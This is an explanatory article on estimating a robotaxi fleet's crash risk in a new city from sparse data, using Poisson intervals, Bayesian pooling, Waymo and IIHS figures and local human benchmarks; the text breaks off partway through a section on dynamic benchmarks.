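# Estimating the crash risk of an autonomous vehicle in a new city from sparse data

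## Crash rates, miles driven and the difficulty of a new city

An autonomous vehicle has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together do all the driving within set conditions. These conditions, called the operational design domain (ODD), are the roads, places, weather and times for which engineers built the system. The usual measure of such a vehicle's safety is its crash rate, the number of crashes per million miles. Finding the rate is mostly a matter of dividing crashes by miles where a fleet has driven for years, but this is impossible in a city where it has not yet driven.

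Waymo, a robotaxi company, publishes its mileage by city. Through June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the vehicle. Of these, 92.1 million were in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Suppose Waymo wants to open in a city where it has no rider-only miles. The regulator there wants to know how often the cars will crash, an insurer has to quote a premium, and Waymo has to decide whether to launch.

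Waymo's average across the five areas, 0.67 any-injury crashes (crashes in which any road user was reportedly hurt) per million miles, is only a rough guide to a new city. The rates range from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, and while some of that spread is chance, some may be real. Waymo estimates that crash rates for human drivers vary far more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, and the order of the cities is different. Los Angeles has Waymo's highest rate but the second-lowest human rate. A city's human crash rate is therefore not enough to predict the rate for an ADS there.

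Early local figures can mislead too. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, compared Waymo's driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but 4% higher in Austin, where it had only just started and the sample was small. By June 2026, after 21 million miles in Austin, Waymo reported that its rate of crashes causing any injury there was 84% below the human rate. The two comparisons use different outcomes and benchmarks, so sample size doesn't fully explain the change, but a judgement based on Waymo's first months in Austin would probably have been wrong.

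### What the rate counts

To interpret a figure like 0.67, a reader needs to know which crashes, miles, roads, software and period it covers. Waymo's figure covers crashes with an alleged injury to anyone inside or outside the car, regardless of fault. It excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo vehicle or the vehicle was in a legal parking space, because the police databases behind the human figures also omit such vehicles. Exposure, the amount of driving in which a crash could have happened, is measured in rider-only miles. The figure covers only surface streets because Waymo has too few freeway miles for a comparison.

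The figure combines every software release to date, because splitting the record by release would leave too few crashes in each group. It therefore covers the service's whole history, though most of the driving is recent because the fleet has grown so much.

The rate of 0.67 does not describe a service in a new city that will use freeways, meet snow (the present cities have next to none) or start on a new release. The choice of which crashes to count can also change the estimate several times over. In *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS figures, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read several companies' written accounts of crashes and judged that only 22% were serious enough for a reasonable person to call the police. An analyst who counted every report would get more than four times as many crashes from the same driving.

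The unit used for the human crash rate needs the same care. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, so the crash-level rate is 0.5 per 100 miles. But two vehicles crashed, so the vehicle-level rate is 1 per 100 miles, which is also the rate each driver experienced. If a single driverless car travels 100 miles and collides with somebody outside the fleet, its rate is also 1 per 100 miles, but it looks twice as dangerous as the human drivers when compared with their crash-level rate.

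The error is easy to make because official summaries often list crashes, not vehicles. In 2022 US police recorded 5,930,496 crashes involving 10,528,849 vehicles over about 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet with 2.5 crashed vehicles per million miles would wrongly appear about 30% worse than human drivers if compared with the first rate, when it is about 24% better by the second. From here on, crash rates are vehicle-level rates.

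### From a rate to a number of crashes

Crashes are rare and scattered, and the standard model for counting such events is the Poisson distribution. If the true rate is λ crashes per million miles and the fleet drives m million miles, the expected number of crashes is λm, and the probability of seeing exactly k of them is

P(k) = e^(−λm) × (λm)^k / k!

The variance of the count also equals λm. That is convenient, because the model needs no second number to describe the scatter.

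The Poisson model assumes that crashes happen independently and at a constant average rate over the miles in question. Some miles can be more dangerous than others. A night-time mile through a bar district can carry ten times the risk of a suburban one, and the total will still follow a Poisson distribution as long as the mix of miles is fixed. The model fails when crashes share a cause. A software fault can affect every car in the fleet in the same week, a flood can affect a dozen at once, and a collision between two fleet cars adds two to a vehicle-level count. Counts then vary more than the model allows, and intervals based on it are too narrow.

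If the new city's true any-injury crash rate is 0.67 per million miles and the fleet drives 2 million miles there in its first months, the expected number of injury crashes is 1.34. The chance of none is 26%, of exactly one 35%, and of three or more 15%. A sensible forecast is zero to three crashes, which will be right about 95% of the time. Those counts correspond to observed rates from 0 to 1.5 per million miles, even if nothing about the cars or the city changes.

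People often confuse that forecast with an interval for the rate. The interval expresses uncertainty about λ and narrows as miles accumulate. With roughly 180 injury crashes over 271 million miles, Waymo's pooled rate has a 95% interval of about 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles. The forecast is for the number of crashes that will happen, which remains uncertain over a short period even when λ is known perfectly. Nobody knows λ in a new city, so a forecast there has to account for both kinds of uncertainty and must be wider than "zero to three".

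### From dents to deaths

Crashes can be ranked by severity, starting with any physical contact, even a scratch, and rising through crashes serious enough for a police report, injuries, airbag deployments, serious injuries and deaths. These categories overlap, since an airbag can deploy without anyone being hurt. Each more severe category has fewer events to count. The table gives Waymo's rates for the more severe categories, its human benchmarks, and the number of crashes to expect in a new city's first 2 million miles if Waymo's average rates applied there unchanged.

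| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Expected in 2 million Waymo miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury reported | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1.3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 0.6 |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 0.1 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

People care most about the bottom row, which is based on about three crashes in Waymo's entire history. Deaths alone are even rarer, and Waymo says it does not report them separately because it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference.

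Data on low-severity events accumulate quickly. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board were already enough to detect moderate-to-large differences in the rates of these events. But in 41% of the crashes Waymo has reported to the federal government, excluding those involving pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, the collision changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph. Researchers can therefore estimate a city's rate of such minor collisions early and precisely while still knowing little about its rate of serious injuries.

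Counts of injury crashes may not reliably predict the number of serious crashes, because the share that are serious can differ between fleets. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have roughly one serious crash for every 18 injury crashes. Applied to Waymo's 180 or so injury crashes, that ratio predicts ten serious ones, but Waymo has had about three. The ratio overestimates serious crashes for Waymo and could underestimate them for another fleet. Three crashes is also a very small sample for estimating a new ratio.

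### Who reports crashes, and who reports miles

The numerator of the rate, the number of crashes, can be drawn from a national source. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, has required named companies to report crashes under its Standing General Order (SGO). The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or with property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. A vehicle counts as involved even without contact if its driving allegedly contributed to the crash. A company must report a crash if the ADS was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

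Companies must report a crash within five days if someone died or went to hospital, any vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle needed a tow. Milder crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that threshold, a company has to report a crash only if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck another. Since June 2025, the data have therefore excluded crashes in which, for example, another driver bumps a robotaxi at a red light and causes trivial damage. Total crash counts from before and after that date use different definitions and aren't directly comparable, although injury and airbag counts should be largely unaffected.

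Companies file these reports on the basis of allegations that no one has yet checked, and two companies may report the same crash. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep confidential three items that an outside analyst would want when applying a crash rate to a new city: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was inside its ODD at the time, and the narrative.

The larger gap is in the denominator, miles driven. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* states that companies need not submit how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. When the agency invited comments on extending the order in 2026, commenters suggested broadening what companies report, but it declined to add mileage. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a program for like-for-like comparison, and notes that the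 agency can still ask for mileage in an investigation. The agency expects about 5,425 reportable ADS crashes a year, but these counts can't be converted to crash rates without mileage.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that such records cannot support a comparison of safety until the outcome, the exposure and the driving conditions all match. They also point out that calculating a crash rate requires mileage data held by the operator, which has an interest in the result. Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, and IIHS found that no other company does. Researchers can still study the mix of crash types without mileage, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company that files reports, but they cannot determine from the mix how often crashes happen.

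California is a partial exception. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) publishes the miles that companies drive under testing permits, which came to more than 9 million in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Mileage filed with the state's Public Utilities Commission also once allowed a comparison of two driverless fleets in San Francisco. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Waymo had fewer crashes per million miles than its human benchmark and that Cruise, then its main rival, had far more. Each fleet had driven only about a million miles or less, and the count included minor crashes. Even so, the result is a good reason not to use Waymo's figures to predict crash rates for other companies' cars.

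### Borrowing from elsewhere

Before a fleet has driven any miles in a new city, an estimate of its crash rate has to start from outside knowledge, which analysts usually make explicit with Bayesian statistics. For example, an analyst might believe before launch that the city's any-injury crash rate is either 0.5 or 1.5 per million miles, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. These probabilities are the prior, and the average rate under them is 0.7. Suppose the fleet then drives 2 million miles and has three injury crashes. By the Poisson formula, the chance of exactly three crashes is 6% if the rate is 0.5 and 22% if it is 1.5.

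Multiplying each prior probability by the matching chance gives 0.049 and 0.045. Rescaled to add up to one, these become 52% and 48%, which are the posterior probabilities, or the analyst's beliefs after seeing the data. The average crash rate is now 0.98, higher than the analyst's starting average but well below the 1.5 given by plain division. With no crashes in those 2 million miles, the average would have dropped to 0.53, not to zero.

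Most of the knowledge in such a prior comes from other cities, and using their records in this way is called pooling. An analyst can give every city the same rate, 0.67, estimate each city's rate from its own record alone, or use partial pooling, which takes a weighted average of the two. If the city's own rate of 1.5 got a credibility weight of 0.3, for example, the estimate would be 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 0.67, or about 0.92. The right weight depends on how many miles have been driven in the city and on how much true rates differ between cities.

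Recent papers use both ideas. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026) gives every stretch of road in a network a posterior distribution for its crash rate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies pooling to robotaxi insurance, blending each city's own rate with a grand mean of 5.59. That mean is about eight times Waymo's any-injury rate because it covers all SGO crashes, including minor ones.

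### Who needs the number

An operator needs a crash risk estimate before the first rider-only mile, and the estimate must apply to the software release it is about to deploy rather than to the average of past releases. The estimate must also separate different driving situations, because a low overall rate can hide one kind of junction that the system handles badly. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes human benchmarks that the company adjusts to each operational design domain (ODD) and severity level, and presents the comparison with them as one of many checks. Waymo treats its published crash rates as validation after deployment. It bases the decision to launch on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

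An insurer needs to forecast how many claims will arrive during the policy and how much each will cost. It also needs crashes sorted by liability, which Waymo's rates don't separate. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. A single crash rate combines the two kinds of crash, though they lead to very different claims. Washington (2026) reported in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that NAMIC, a trade association of US insurers, wants credible loss data on frequency, severity, causation and repair costs before its members price automated miles differently.

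A public authority has to consider everyone on the road and every company that applies, including those with no published mileage. It needs to compare robotaxis with the driving they would replace, and to have some idea of how high the risk could plausibly be, because it can attach conditions. Rules that California adopted in April 2026 let the state limit a fleet's size and where, how fast and in what weather it drives. The rules, summarized in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), also require data on miles traveled. The federal regulatory agenda, published by the White House budget office (OMB), lists a planned NHTSA rulemaking on metrics to predict and track the safety of automated driving.

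California also requires a safety case and, for cars, 50,000 miles of testing in each phase before commercial service. That is too few miles to estimate a crash rate reliably. At Waymo's average rate, a system would average 0.03 injury crashes over 50,000 miles. A system that crashed as often as the human drivers in Waymo's benchmark would have an 83% chance of completing those miles without an injury crash.

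## What the new city's own miles can show

After a few months in a new city, a fleet has a local crash count and mileage, which give a crash rate. With only a handful of crashes, chance strongly affects that rate, so it should be reported with an interval. Waymo (2025) publishes an exact Poisson interval with each of its city rates, and anyone with the count and mileage can calculate one.

Suppose a fleet has k crashes in m million miles. The upper limit of a 95% interval is the rate at which the fleet would have only a 2.5% chance of k or fewer crashes. The lower limit is the rate at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of k or more. In symbols:

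lower = χ²(0.025; 2k) / 2m

upper = χ²(0.975; 2k + 2) / 2m

Here χ²(p; d) is the value below which a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom falls with probability p. Most spreadsheets have a function for it. The chi-squared distribution applies because the distance a fleet drives before its first, second or tenth crash, once rescaled, follows it.

For two crashes in m million miles, the limits are 0.242/m and 7.22/m crashes per million miles. Waymo has had two crashes with a serious injury or death in San Francisco over 82.4 million miles, so the limits on its rate there are 0.003 and 0.088 per million miles. The human benchmark is 0.39, more than four times the upper limit. Two crashes in half a million miles would give an interval from 0.5 to 14, which is too wide to be much use.

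"Exact" means the calculation uses the Poisson distribution itself, not the bell curve often used to approximate it. With two crashes, the bell curve would put the lower limit below zero. But the exact interval accounts only for chance, not for the fleet moving to different streets next year or someone reclassifying a crash.

### When there have been no crashes

With no crashes the lower limit is zero, and the upper limit takes one line to derive. For k = 0 the Poisson formula reduces to e^(−λm), and setting that probability to 5% gives

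λ = −ln(0.05) / m = 2.996 / m, or about 3 / m

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is one-sided because the whole 5% allowance for error covers the possibility that the true rate is above it. That suits a regulator who only wants to know how high the rate could be. A two-sided interval allows 2.5% at each end, which raises the upper limit to 3.69/m. An analyst should choose between them before looking at the count, since the choice can change the conclusion.

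The table shows both applied to Waymo's crashes through June 2026 that involved a serious injury or death. The counts are calculated from the rates and miles Waymo publishes.

| City | Million miles | Crashes | Two-sided 95% interval, per million miles | One-sided 95% upper limit | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 | 0.0003 to 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 2 | 0.003 to 0.088 | 0.076 | 0.39 |
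| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 0 to 0.055 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 0 to 0.175 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 0 to 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo has had no serious crashes in three cities, and its charts show all three as 100% better than human drivers, but the strength of the evidence varies widely. In Los Angeles, even the upper limit on Waymo's rate is well under half the human rate. In Atlanta, the record is compatible with a rate of 0.35 per million miles, which is more than 50% above the human benchmark. A fleet that caused serious crashes as often as Atlanta's human drivers would have had a 15% chance of completing Waymo's 8.6 million miles there without one.

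In Austin, the result depends on which bound is used. The one-sided bound of 0.14 is below the benchmark of 0.17, so a regulator who had settled on that test could conclude that Waymo beats human drivers on serious crashes there. The two-sided limit is 0.175, just above the benchmark, and would not support that conclusion. The evidence seems fairly good, but a few more serious crashes could overturn it.

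The result might also change if a police report arrives late. Waymo takes the severity of these crashes from police reports that it gets through public records requests, and it marks a crash as "unknown" if the report has not arrived by publication. A single serious crash confirmed later in Austin would raise the one-sided bound from 0.14 to 0.23. Waymo has changed its counts before. In October 2024 it revised how it identifies injury crashes and moved six earlier ones into the any-injury group, which matters little in a record of 180. In a city with no such crashes, adding even one can change the conclusion.

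### How many miles each outcome needs

The same 8.6 million miles in Atlanta are enough to compare Waymo with human drivers on a milder outcome, crashes causing any injury. Waymo had seven of these, which gives an interval of 0.33 to 1.67 crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 6.44. Whether the mileage is enough depends on how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, which is about 56 for any injury and about two for serious injury.

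This makes it possible to calculate the required mileage in advance. If the human rate is H crashes per million miles, a fleet with no crashes needs 3/H million miles to show, with one-sided 95% confidence, that its rate is lower. Real fleets have crashes, so they need more. A fleet whose true rate is 80% below the human rate needs about 6.3/H million miles for at least an 80% chance of passing the same test. Human drivers would average 6.3 crashes over that distance, and the fleet passes if it has two or fewer. If the fleet's true rate is half the human rate, it needs 19.4/H million miles and passes with twelve or fewer crashes.

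The next table uses Waymo's human benchmarks for Austin, except for fatal crashes, where it uses the human rate on surface streets in Waymo's first four cities. That rate comes from crash and mileage totals in the study by Teoh and colleagues.

| Outcome | Human rate, per million miles | Million miles if the fleet has no crashes | If its true rate is 80% lower | If its true rate is 50% lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
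| Any injury | 3.25 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 6.0 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 2.32 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.17 | 18 | 37 | 110 |
| Death | 0.022 | 140 | 290 | 880 |

A fleet that drives a million miles a month in the new city, with rates 80% below those of human drivers, could expect to need about two months to show that its injury rate is lower. It would need three years for serious injuries and 24 years for deaths. By then its software, and probably the city's traffic, would be very different. Local miles alone would therefore take too long to give a regulator a useful answer on deaths.

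### The RAND calculation of 2016

This argument dates from *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. In it, Kalra and Paddock asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had then covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, almost always with a trained operator at the wheel. Some people hoped that more test driving would show whether the cars were safe before they went on sale.

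Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to compare its death rate with that of human drivers, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles nationally in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This calculation is a form of the rule of three. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the fleet would need to observe 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. To have an 80% chance of showing that it was 20% better than human drivers, if it really was, it would need 11 billion miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles, 400 years to drive 8.8 billion and about 500 years to drive 11 billion.

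The conclusion that developers could not show that their vehicles were safe through test driving alone became one of the most familiar in the field. Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would be too few to draw statistical conclusions about safety and reliability.

For injuries, that has turned out too pessimistic, as Atlanta shows. The mathematics was sound, but the headline figures depended on assumptions that no longer hold for Waymo, including a fleet of 100 cars and a 20% improvement. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a fleet that is 50% better needs only a tenth of the miles needed by one that is 20% better. They said the figures would change with the assumptions, and they gave much lower ones for injuries, starting at 3.9 million miles for a fleet with no injuries.

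Other assumptions made the task look easier than it is. Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as a known constant, although it changes from year to year and many injuries go unreported. They pointed out that allowing for this would require even more miles. Their calculation also holds the fleet's own rate constant while the miles accumulate, which is unlikely over 12.5 years of software development and even less likely over 500.

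Reusing the formulas for one city requires a human benchmark in the same unit as the fleet's record. The figure of 1.09 counts people killed per 100 million miles on all roads, whereas a fleet's record counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes. On surface streets in Waymo's cities, human drivers have about 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles. A fleet without a fatal crash would need about 140 million miles there to show that it matches them, half of RAND's figure.

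Second, the formula for comparing two rates uses the bell curve, which Kalra and Paddock recommend only when the expected count is above 30. For a fleet that is 80% better than human drivers, the formula gives 1.9/H million miles. That is too low, because even a fleet with no crashes needs 3/H million miles, so the table above uses exact Poisson probabilities.

The RAND conclusion still holds for deaths. Waymo's whole fleet has only now driven about 271 million miles, and it has driven far fewer in any single city. A Bayesian prior would help, but only by adding knowledge from outside the city.

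### The IIHS study and its four cities

The best independent example of local estimates is the IIHS study of July 2026. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and merged the duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped about a quarter because the incident happened off public roads, was not a crash, or occurred while a person was driving, and two more because their narratives were unusable. That left 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles.

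The three researchers judged whether each crash was police-reportable by imagining the car without its costly sensors and famous name. At least two of them had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases. They judged 80 crashes reportable, 79 possibly reportable and 577 not reportable. To be cautious, they included the possible ones, for a total of 159. Of these, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, 64 of them with no human driver.

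Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had about 900,000 police-reported crashes in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Both rates exclude freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval, 60% to 75%).

The coding adds more uncertainty than chance does. Without the 39 maybes among the 64 crashes, Waymo's rate would be 0.50 per million, 88% below the human rate and well outside that interval. Teoh and colleagues also checked their judgments against the federal reports and found signs of police involvement in 68% of the yes cases, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the noes. The ordering is reassuring, and they took the 68% as a hint that their count was, if anything, too high. Still, some of the crashes they left out did involve the police.

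By city the results were as follows. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals calculated from the study's counts and miles.

| City | Million driverless miles | Crashes | Waymo rate | 95% interval | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 0.75 to 1.56 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 1.01 to 2.30 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.17 | 6 | 1.16 | 0.43 to 2.53 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
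| Austin | 0.555 | 2 | 3.60 | 0.44 to 13.0 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

In the first three cities, the human rate is above the whole interval, though only narrowly in San Francisco. Six crashes were enough to show this in Los Angeles because human drivers would have had about 21 over the same distance.

### Two crashes in Austin

Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* described Austin as the exception, based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. The interval for Austin's crash rate runs from 0.44 to 13.0 per million miles, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate.

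Human drivers would have had 1.93 crashes over that distance. Crashes come in whole numbers, so two was the closest Waymo could have come to matching them, and the 4% figure is just the gap between 1.93 and 2. With one crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48% below the human rate, and with three it would have been 55% above. If the researchers had judged one of the two crashes too minor for a police report, Waymo's crash rate in Austin would have been about half the human rate.

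Even with no crashes, the one-sided upper bound would have been 5.4 per million miles, well above the human rate of 3.48, so no result in those 555,000 miles could have shown that Waymo was safer than Austin's drivers. Five or more crashes would have been evidence that it was worse. Anyone could have worked out both of these things before seeing the data.

Even if Waymo's true crash rate in Austin had been 68% below the human rate, as it was across the four cities, Waymo would have had about a one in eight chance of two or more crashes there. With four cities in the table, a result like Austin's in one of them is not very surprising.

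In a new city, the fleet's record is always smaller than the human one, so it determines the uncertainty in the comparison. Teoh and colleagues described the Austin sample as relatively small for both human drivers and Waymo, but the human sample included 32,843 crashes, enough to estimate the human rate to within about 1% if chance is the only source of error. Waymo gives an example using its own record of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. Once the human benchmark covers more than about 100 million miles, adding billions more barely changes the interval for the comparison.

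Waymo later recorded 11 any-injury crashes in 21.1 million miles in Austin, which gives an interval of 0.26 to 0.93 per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.25. This is strong evidence of a lower injury rate, but it doesn't correct the 4% figure, because most police-reportable crashes injure nobody.

In the same IIHS study, Waymo's cars crashed 4% more often than human drivers in Austin but had no injury crashes, over the same 555,000 miles. The apparent 100% reduction in injury crashes deserves no more trust than the 4% increase in crashes overall. The upper bound on Waymo's injury crash rate was 5.4 per million miles, nearly four times the human rate of about 1.4.

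Injury counts also depend partly on whether anyone is in the car. Of the 64 driverless Waymo vehicles in the IIHS study, 31 were empty. Twenty-five of those 31 crashes damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 in which the Waymo had people on board. A fleet that drives many empty miles while it waits for customers will have a lower injury rate for that reason alone. An airbag count avoids this problem because Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside.

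### "Not significant" and "no difference"

The Austin comparison was not statistically significant, meaning the data would not be surprising if Waymo and human drivers had equal crash rates. The data were also compatible with a Waymo rate of one-eighth the human rate or almost four times it, so the result doesn't show that the two were about equally safe. Kalra and Paddock call the failure to detect a real improvement a Type II error, and warn that it could delay a technology that would save lives. A fleet that is worse than human drivers can also produce a nonsignificant result, and in a new city failing to detect that is at least as worrying.

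The IIHS study has a less extreme case. It found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often, with an interval from 65% less often to 3% more often. The result is not statistically significant, but nearly all of the interval is on the side of fewer crashes, so reading it as "no difference" would mean choosing one of the less likely values.

Small groups within a large study, like small cities, have too few crashes for a precise estimate. The 64 driverless crashes included three with cyclists, which put Waymo's rate of such crashes 19% above the human rate, with an interval from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times as high. Over its 271 million miles, Waymo now reports nine crashes with injured cyclists, 86% fewer than the 65 its benchmark predicts. The outcomes again differ, but the three earlier crashes were too few to support a theory about cyclists.

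It would help if operators published the interval for every city from the start, however wide. An earlier version of Waymo's safety page left out the Atlanta comparisons because, with limited mileage, they were "not yet statistically significant". Waymo still published its Atlanta miles in the meantime, and it added the city to the comparisons in June (Waymo, 2026). Waiting for a set number of miles does no harm, but if an operator waits for significance, a city can appear only once its results look clearly good or clearly bad.

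### No crashes and no risk

Atlanta also shows that an early count of zero crashes can be misleading. Through March 2025 Waymo had no reportable crashes of any kind there. Fifteen months later it had seven injury crashes. The cars had not necessarily become more dangerous, since at a rate of 0.81 injury crashes per million miles, one is unlikely in the first few hundred thousand miles. The IIHS data show a similar pattern in Los Angeles, with no police-reportable crashes in 140,000 miles in 2023 and six in the following 5 million.

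A count of zero is especially easy to misread for deaths, because even a fleet no safer than human drivers can go tens of millions of miles without one. The IIHS study found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles and listed the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate as 0.00, with no uncertainty interval. Human drivers would be expected to have 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, and a fleet with the same fatal crash rate would have none about a third of the time.

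A record with no serious crashes is still evidence, and we can weigh it by comparing how likely it would be under different crash rates. If Waymo's rate of serious crashes in Atlanta were the same as its average across all five cities, it would have had a 91% chance of none so far. At the human rate, the chance would have been 15%. The clean record is therefore about six times as likely at Waymo's average rate as at the human rate. In Austin, where the fleet has driven more than twice as far, the same calculation gives a ratio of 28 to one.

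## Using local human drivers as a baseline

A city with no driverless miles still has years of police crash records and traffic counts, which an analyst can use to estimate how often local human drivers crash. This estimate gives a regulator a standard for the fleet to beat. It may also help predict the fleet's own crash rate, but it is much less reliable for that purpose.

The records need to be local because human risk varies so much from place to place. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) describes a study of the 50 most populous urban areas in the United States, in which drivers in Memphis had fatal crashes on surface streets 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston. The national average is about three times Boston's rate and a third of Memphis's. A robotaxi in Boston could therefore be twice as dangerous as local drivers and still look safer than the national average.

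### From police records to a crash rate

The analyst first decides which roads and vehicles to include. Robotaxis are passenger cars, and Waymo's comparisons cover surface streets, so the analyst excludes trucks, buses and freeway driving from the human data. Across the same 50 areas, the fatal crash rate on surface streets is 2.3 times the rate on freeways, so a benchmark that mixed the two would be too low for a fleet that stays off freeways.

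The crashes and miles used to calculate a human crash rate must cover the same types of vehicles and roads. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2017 study of Google's cars that divided passenger-vehicle crashes on all roads by the miles all vehicles drove on city-maintained roads. Including other vehicles' miles lowers the human rate, while excluding miles on other roads raises it, and it's hard to tell which effect is larger. Small mismatches can be tolerable. Teoh and colleagues kept all vehicle types in their human data because the mileage figures don't separate them and passenger vehicles drive more than 90% of urban miles.

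Suppose police in an imaginary county recorded 1,632 passenger vehicles in injury crashes on surface streets last year. The miles driven come from the Highway Performance Monitoring System, a federal database of traffic on individual stretches of road. Each stretch's length is multiplied by its average daily traffic and by 365, and the results add up to, say, 1,000 million miles for the year. The police-reported rate is then 1.63 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles.

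Those miles are estimated, because the published road-level data leave out most small local streets. California estimates the missing miles with a model based on fuel consumption, while Arizona relies partly on past travel patterns and population growth.

### Crashes that nobody reported

Human drivers often exchange details after a crash and leave without calling the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and Waymo corrects its any-injury benchmark for this. If police records include 68% of injury crashes, the count should be divided by 0.68, which raises it by 47%, not 32%. In the imaginary county, this raises the count from 1,632 vehicles to 2,400 and the rate to 2.4 per million miles.

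The 32% comes from national police and insurance data and a telephone survey. Waymo acknowledges that it has no straightforward way to calculate an uncertainty interval for the figure and that reporting may vary by location, so it makes sense to calculate the result with and without the correction. Without it, Waymo's benchmark for all five cities falls from 3.77 to 2.56, and its advantage over human drivers falls from 82% to 74%. In Los Angeles, where the gap is narrowest, the advantage falls from 65% to 49%.

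Waymo does not correct its human benchmarks for unreported airbag crashes or serious injuries. Nobody has estimated how many airbag crashes go unreported, but any that do are missing from the airbag benchmark. That benchmark is therefore, if anything, too low, which would make Waymo look worse in the comparison.

Records of minor crashes may be too incomplete to correct. California requires police to report only injury crashes to the state, and some agencies report few or none of the others. In June 2025, Waymo removed its comparison of police-reported crashes from its main results page, noting that gaps in California's records made it hard to compare with other places. An analyst in a new city should find out which crashes the state collects records of before choosing which crash outcome to compare.

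### Reweighting by where the fleet will drive

The rate of 2.4 covers all the county's drivers, who drive half their miles in the suburbs, while a robotaxi fleet drives where people hail rides. In *Dynamic Benchmarks*, Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024) adjusted for this difference by dividing the map into cells and weighting each cell's human crash rate by the fleet's miles there. Here is the imaginary county divided into four cells, using the corrected crash counts.

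| Cell | Human miles (millions) | Vehicles in injury crashes | Human rate per million miles | Share of human miles | Planned share of fleet miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown | 100 | 600 | 6.0 | 10% | 30% |
| Inner districts | 200 | 600 | 3.0 | 20% | 30% |
| Suburbs | 500 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 50% | 30% |
| Outskirts | 200 | 200 | 1.0 | 20% | 10% |

If the fleet drives mₛ miles in cell s, and human drivers there crash at the rate λₛ, then

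dynamic benchmark = Σ (mₛ × λₛ) / Σ mₛ

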